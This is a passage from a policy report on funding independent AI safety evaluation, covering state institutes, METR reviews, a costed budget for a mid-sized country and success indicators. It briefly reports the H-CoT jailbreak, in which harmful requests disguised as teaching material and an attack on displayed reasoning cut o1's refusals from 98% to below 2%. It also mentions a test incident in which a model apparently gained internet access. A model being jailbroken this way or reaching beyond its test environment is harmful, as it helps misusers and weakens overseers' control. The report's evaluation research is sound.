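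That figure was unflattering to a named American product and appeared in a government publication, but the institute presented it as a lesson in how to design tests. It did not warn anyone about the model or dispute anything Anthropic had said. CAISI does not appear to have published anything about an American developer that resembles the DeepSeek report, which listed many shortcomings and compared DeepSeek with its rivals.

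The order to stop publishing model assessments cannot explain this for the period before June 2026. One possible reason is national rivalry. Another is that CAISSI needs American developers' agreement to test their models before release, but needs nothing from DeepSeek. Both explanations fit the existing record equally well. A critical report on an American open-weight model would help distinguish between them, because CAISSI could write one without the developer's cooperation.

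### Two university studies

Most of the developer claims that university researchers have contradicted were ones that anyone could test from outside the company. OpenAI, for example, had presented its o1 model's ability to reason about safety rules as a protection against misuse. In *H-CoT* (2025), Kuo, Zhang and colleagues sent commercial models, including o1, dangerous requests disguised as teaching material. At first o1 refused about 98% of them. Its refusal rate fell below 2% when the researchers used an attack based on the reasoning that such models display to users.

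The study also found that o1 refused less often after OpenAI updated it, even without a special attack. One limitation is that a model that fails to refuse has not necessarily given useful help, so the fall in the refusal rate from 98% to 2% is better evidence about the safeguard than about the danger.

The second study needed no access to a model. SWE-bench is a set of real programming problems on which developers advertise their models' scores. In 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a version from which people had removed faulty problems. A model's solution is accepted if it passes the automatic tests supplied with the problem. In *UTBoost* (2025), Yu, Zhu and colleagues wrote extra tests and ran them on solutions that had already passed. They found 345 wrong solutions that the original tests had accepted. Corrections affected 24.4% of the entries on the Verified leaderboard and changed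 11 rankings.

Nobody could have blocked *UTBoost*, because the problems and solutions were already public. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, citing faulty tests and the risk that models had seen the answers in training. There is no sign that *UTBoost* caused the decision, but OpenAI had come to agree with its main criticism.

University affiliations alone are not enough to count these two papers as successes for research councils. *UTBoost* came from universities in Illinois and Shenzhen. *H-CoT* came from Duke University, National Tsing Hua University and the consulting firm Accenture, so public money cannot have paid for all of it. A council that wanted to claim either result would have to find its own grant in the acknowledgements. The studies do establish that some research contradicting a developer costs little, since a council could pay for dozens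 of studies like *UTBoost* with what one Turing AI fellow receives.

### Credits in developers' own documents

Many findings by state institutes reach the public only through system cards, the documents that developers publish with new models. In the recent cards that Transformer compared, OpenAI and Anthropic credited UK AISI with finding vulnerabilities but did not credit CAISI with any. However, OpenAI credited CAISI in September 2025 with finding two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent.

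When a developer's card credits an institute with finding a fault, that is good evidence that the fault was real, because a company has little reason to invent faults in its own product. It is much weaker evidence that the institute is independent. If an institute finds eight faults, and the developer fixes five and lists only those, the card is accurate and the institute looks useful, but readers don't learn of the other three. The developer also decides when the public learns of the faults and how serious they sound.

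When an institute publishes the finding itself, readers also learn that it was able and willing to do so. For example, UK AISI disclosed the Mythos 5 incident on 4 August, eleven weeks before Anthropic's own assessment appeared.

Reassuring results from a company are weaker evidence still. After its own incidents, Anthropic searched its records of past tests for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the search flagged. Anthropic found the four incidents it already knew about and no others as serious. The search was worthwhile, and only Anthropic could have run it. But an outsider cannot tell whether Claude, which was also the model under investigation, missed anything.

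### The cases compared

| Case | Who paid for or employed the researchers | Access | Could the developer have stopped publication? | Developer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **State institutes** | | | | |
| Järviniemi and colleagues on Mythos 5 | British government | Full reasoning, with hacking filters off | No such right disclosed | Published its own assessment, which agreed on the main facts |
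| CAISSI on DeepSeek | US government | Downloaded weights | No | No known public reply |
| **Non-profit** | | | | |
| Jurkovic and colleagues on misalignment, October | METR's donors | Internal version of the risk report | Yes, by veto | Used neither its veto nor its right to redact |
| METR on automated research, November | METR's donors | Internal report and extensive company data | No veto, but could redact | Redacted much of the evidence in the companion assessment |
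| **Universities** | | | | |
| *H-CoT* on o1 and other models | Two universities and Accenture | Commercial versions | No, though it could have closed accounts | No known public reply |
| *UTBoost* on SWE-bench | Two universities | Public data only | No | OpenAI later dropped the benchmark for similar reasons |

Developers had the most control over publication where outsiders saw the most company information. The main exception is the Mythos 5 investigation, where the institute produced the central evidence in its own test. This suggests that a public funder gets more independence from a team that can run experiments on a model than from one that reviews a company's documents, even if the documents contain more information. A team that runs its own experiments owns the results, so it doesn't have to ask the company before quoting them, as document reviewers do.

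The two METR reviews also show that a veto and a power to redact do different damage. A veto could have blocked the whole October review, but it was published in full. In November, the conclusions were safe, but redactions removed much of the evidence. When a review contradicts a developer, losing the evidence can be nearly as bad as losing the whole review, unless readers already trust the reviewer.

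### Studies that nobody can count

Any list like this leaves out findings that a developer or government suppressed and studies that nobody began. It can therefore show that a programme's design is capable of producing research that contradicts a developer, but not how often the design fails to do so.

METR has the right to say when a company has redacted something, so readers can sometimes tell that evidence was suppressed and can compare one assessment with the next. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. In its October review, eight months later, it had to say that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence. Readers could not have seen that change if the contract had kept the redactions secret, and the public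 might never have heard of the October review if Anthropic had vetoed it.

Comparisons between developers are unreliable because they miss the studies that were never begun. Suppose two developers each make 50 false claims about their models. One releases its weights, so outsiders can test 40 of its claims, and they refute 20. The other keeps its weights secret and gives access to a single institute, which tests five claims and refutes four. The open developer now has five times as many published contradictions, although both made the same number of false claims. CAISI's report on DeepSeek partly reflects this effect.

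A funder can learn which studies its own researchers gave up, though not which ones nobody thought of. It could ask every grant holder to report which planned tests they dropped and why, then publish the totals without names. If a third of those tests were dropped for lack of access to one company's models, that would be worth knowing, and it would not appear in any paper.

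## A worked budget for a mid-sized country

The hypothetical country in this example has good universities but no company that trains frontier models. Its government has set aside £50 million a year for five years for AI safety research. The example uses autumn 2026 prices throughout, at $1.34 to the pound. In reality, salaries would rise, and a flat budget would pay for fewer people each year.

### What each item costs

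The UK AI Security Institute's top research salary is £145,000, according to its September 2026 job advert, *Misuse Red Team*. The employer also pays for a pension, an office and equipment. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, multiplies salaries by 1.8 to cover such costs, a ratio it checked against NIST's budget. On that basis, a senior researcher costs £261,000 a year.

An institute also needs junior staff, so the plans below use a salary of £110,000, the middle of UK AISI's scale, which the same multiplier raises to £198,000. One support worker on £65,000 for every six researchers adds about £20,000 per researcher, again after the multiplier. A further 10% for outside experts brings the total to roughly £240,000 per researcher.

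University staff are cheaper. The Alan Turing Institute advertises salaries of up to £51,465 for a research associate and £58,482 for a senior one. A team with one senior associate on £58,000, three associates on £50,000 each and a fifth of the time of a professor on £100,000 costs about £410,000 a year at the same multiplier. Universities calculate overheads differently, so this figure is rough. The Alignment Project's average grant of £450,000 would fund this team for 13 months, excluding computing costs.

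The budget for computing is £100,000 ($134,000) per researcher per year, less than a quarter of the $600,000 that the median OpenAI researcher's AI agents cost at list prices. It would cover:

- 30,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, or between three and four chips running all year, for $82,200. This uses the mid-October price of $2.74 an hour in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).
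- 3,000 test runs at $10 each, the average that the AI Security Institute reports for hacking tests with a limit of 50 million tokens.
- About $87 per working day for AI agents.

Chip rental is the least certain of these costs. The median advertised price in October was $3.53 an hour, and at that price the chips and test runs alone would exceed the budget.

Secure premises could cost more than everything else. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a much larger version of the American center, then called CAISI, with a computer cluster that could hold a developer's model weights and withstand attacks by foreign states. The proposal, written by a fellow on a part-time policy programme, estimates that the center would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Setting it up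 would take 46% to 82% of this country's five-year budget, and even the lower estimate of the running cost equals the whole £50 million a year.

The cluster would need only 128 to 512 chips. Renting 128 H100s all year would cost about $3 million, so the chips are a small part of the bill. The country in this example should leave model weights with the developers. It would instead equip secure rooms for classified questions, confidential documents and remote access to models. The plans include £1.5 million a year for these rooms, which is a guess not based on a published price.

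### The American estimate as a check

The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million (£63 million) a year, although its appendix says "up to" $84 million. The think tank wanted Congress and the White House to spend more. It listed the tasks the Trump administration had given CAISI, estimated the staff each would need, and compared the result with bodies such as UK AISI. It also spoke to people at organisations that test AI models.

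The estimate includes $24.6 million for developing tests and standards, $13.7 million for running tests and monitoring AI progress, $10.2 million for sharing findings and working with industry and other countries, and $3.5 million for bringing experts into government. The remaining $32 million or so covers management and support staff, overheads, contractors and computing. A reduced center, with basic tests and little outside work, would cost $26 million.

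The think tank's percentages imply about 185 staff and $5.7 million for computing, or about $31,000 per person. That might be enough for people who mainly send questions to models, but it would leave very little for retraining the models.

### Three plans

In the first plan, a research council spends everything on university teams. In the second, the government employs all the researchers in one institute. In the third, the council gives most of the money to universities, under grant agreements that guarantee their right to publish. An institute with 25 researchers negotiates access to models, runs the tests that need classified information and looks after the secure rooms. It has no vote on grants, because its need for developers' goodwill could affect its choices.

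| £ million a year at full strength | All grants | All institute | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| University teams, with computing | 47.0 | 0 | 35.6 |
| Institute staff, with computing | 0 | 48.3 | 8.5 |
| Secure premises | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Running the grant programme (5%) | 2.5 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Reserve | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Total | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

A university team costs £810,000 a year, including computing, and an institute researcher costs £340,000. The mixture has the largest reserve so that teams can get money quickly when a test needs more runs than expected.

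| | All grants | All institute | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 232 in 58 teams | 142 | 201: 25 in the institute and 176 in 44 teams |
| Computing per researcher | £100,000 | £100,000 | £100,000, plus the reserve |
| First result | About 22 months | About 12 months | 12 months from the institute, 22 from universities |
| Protected if a minister turns hostile after two years | About 39 teams | Nobody | About 29 teams |
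| Researchers who must change projects if developers withdraw special access | None | About 71 | About 48 |

The figure of 142 institute researchers is probably too high. At the spending per researcher that the Institute for Progress assumes, the number would be about 127. At UK AISI's rate it would be closer to 85, though UK AISI's budget also pays for policy staff and other work.

The university figures have a different weakness, because the country may not have enough suitable researchers. The Alignment Project had applicants from 42 countries, and the UK government reports that its 60 grants went to eight countries. One mid-sized country is unlikely to fill 58 good teams in the first year. All three plans therefore start with a third of their researchers, rise to two-thirds in the second year and reach full size in year three. This leaves roughly £50 million unspent over the five years,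 which the programme should use to extend the best projects into a sixth year if the finance ministry allows it.

#### Time to a first result

The Alignment Project took about seven months from its launch to its first awards. Adding three months for hiring and a year for research gives 22 months. The council could save five of these months by working as fast as some foundations do. For example, Astralis Foundation promises final decisions within eight weeks for *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, its call offering about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer.

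An institute can start sooner because it doesn't have to run a competition. UK AISI published early evaluations of five unnamed models in May 2024, six months after its founding, according to Longterm Wiki's *UK AI Safety Institute renamed to AI Security Institute*. But it grew out of an existing government taskforce and had unusual help from developers. Twelve months is a more cautious guess for an institute without those advantages.

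#### A hostile minister

Suppose that after two years a new minister wants to end criticism of AI companies. Under the all-institute plan, the minister could change the institute's focus by announcement, as Kyle did with UK AISI, or tell it to stop publishing. Reports and software already released would survive, but nothing would protect unfinished work.

In the other two plans, two-thirds of the university teams would already have signed grants running to the end of the programme. Those grants are safe only if the agreements forbid cancellation for political reasons and the council pays each year in advance. Even then, the minister could stop the final third of the awards.

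#### Losing access to models

Another government can also cut off access to models. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure first. According to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model for British testing.

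The White House then dropped its request, as The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which was long enough to miss a whole test, because UK AISI once had less than a week with a new Claude model. Britain is a close American ally and has the largest institute of its kind. A smaller country would have less to bargain with and might never get early access.

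The last row of the table assumes that half the institute's researchers, and one university team in five under the mixture, depend on access that only a developer can give. If they lost it, they could move to open-weight models but could no longer check the claims they had set out to check. Researchers in the all-grants plan lose nothing because they never had special access, but this also means they could never have tested a claim about a model's internals.

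The mixed plan supports 31 fewer researchers than the all-grants plan, but it creates an institute that can negotiate with developers and receive secret warnings from allies. That seems worthwhile only if the institute gets better access to developers' models than the public interface provides. The government could decide in advance that if the institute doesn't have such access after two years, it will shrink to three security-cleared officials and the council will spend the savings on about ten more university teams.

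### If the budget or prices change

#### With £10 million a year

The mixture does not scale down well, because secure premises would take 15% of a £10 million budget. An all-institute plan would employ 25 researchers, with about half the funding that the Institute for Progress considers the minimum for a useful American center.

Grants are the better choice at this size. Ten university teams, with 40 researchers in total, would cost £8.1 million. Three security-cleared officials to deal with allies and developers would cost about £0.7 million, and running the grants another £0.5 million. The rest would be a reserve for computing. Canada's institute has a little over half this budget, so the example is not unrealistically small.

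#### If computing costs double

Chip rental prices have been volatile. 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that H100 rents rose 22% in the month to 7 September, and that the newer B200 rented for $6.75 an hour. By 28 November the B200 price was $9.52, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The two reports may measure prices differently, so the apparent 41% rise is only a rough guide.

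Researchers may also need more computing even if the price stays the same. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. At the earlier price of $85 per 100 million tokens, a billion-token run would cost $850, so the 3,000 runs in this budget would cost $2.55 million per researcher.

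If each researcher needed £200,000 of computing, the all-grants plan would shrink from 232 researchers to 156, the all-institute plan from 142 to 110, and the mixture from 201 to 133. The all-grants plan would lose a larger share of its researchers than the all-institute plan, because computing already makes up half the cost of university teams, but it would still fund more researchers.

#### If several countries share an institute

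No state institute appears to be owned jointly by several governments. The nearest example is the Alignment Project, a fund that British, Canadian and Australian government bodies paid into, according to UK AISI. One country's institute ran the fund, and the contributors did not share a laboratory.

Suppose five countries with £10 million a year each pool their budgets. Together they could afford the mixture, with 201 researchers. Separately they would have 200 university researchers and 15 officials. Pooling hardly changes the number of researchers, but it gives the countries a proper institute and secure rooms that none could sensibly buy alone.

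If five richer countries with £50 million each shared the mixture's institute, each would pay £2 million instead of £10 million and could use the savings to fund nine more university teams. They could also consider the secure cluster from the American proposal, since setting it up would cost 9% to 16% of their combined five-year budget.

One hostile minister could withdraw only a fifth of a shared institute's money. However, requiring every government's consent before publication would give each a veto. The founding agreement should let the director publish unless a majority of members object in writing on security grounds. Members would also have to recognise one another's security clearances. Developers might prefer one negotiation to five, but they and the US government might worry that five governments are more likely to leak a secret than one.

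### How to tell whether the programme works

An official annual report is a poor source of evidence. DSIT reports how many models UK AISI has tested, but its only key indicator for the area of work that includes the institute is the share of adults who say they have recently seen potentially harmful content online.

Outsiders can ask for better documents. DSIT took 18 days to answer a freedom of information request, disclosing that the 2023 AI Safety Summit had cost it £27.7 million (*Response*, 2024). It withheld part of its answer to another 2024 request, about its funding and workforce. Legislators can ask too. Narayan answered a parliamentary question about supercomputer capacity within six days (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

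The programme's rules should require the documents below, with secrets removed where necessary. The country should also keep the programme under its freedom of information law, unlike Britain, which exempted ARIA from its own. The numbers are based on the mixture.

| After | Sign that it works | Sign that it is failing | Document to request |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | About 15 teams have grants that guarantee publication | Officials or companies can block papers | Signed grant agreements |
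| One year | The institute has agreed how long and how deeply it can test models | The agreement gives a developer a veto | Access agreement |
| Three years | Teams have tested specific claims by developers and published the results, including favourable ones | Most planned tests of closed models never began | Register of planned and completed tests |
| Three years | Access is no worse after critical reports | Test periods repeatedly shrink after criticism | Log of days and type of access for each model |
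| Three years | Experienced staff stay, or leave for varied employers | Most leavers join companies whose models they tested | Yearly totals of leavers by type of employer |
| Five years | Another team has reproduced the main disputed findings | Nobody outside can obtain the data or repeat the tests | Replication reports and data-sharing records |
| Five years | Ministers renew the programme after it has embarrassed a developer | Ministers cut critical projects without a scientific reason | Renewal decision and the reviewers' advice |

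The Federation of American Scientists recommends that government auditors review the center it proposes after three years, and that the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, judge the quality of the center's research. This country could use both kinds of review, since a financial auditor can find out whether a report is missing but may not notice that a test was too weak to find anything.

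If no team has contradicted a developer after five years, the developers' claims may have been true, or the tests may have been poor. The council could check the quality of the tests by paying a separate group to hide faults in open-weight models and asking the council's teams to look for them. A team's failure to find similar faults in a developer's model would be fairly reassuring if the teams had found 16 of 20 hidden faults, but would mean very little if they had found only three.
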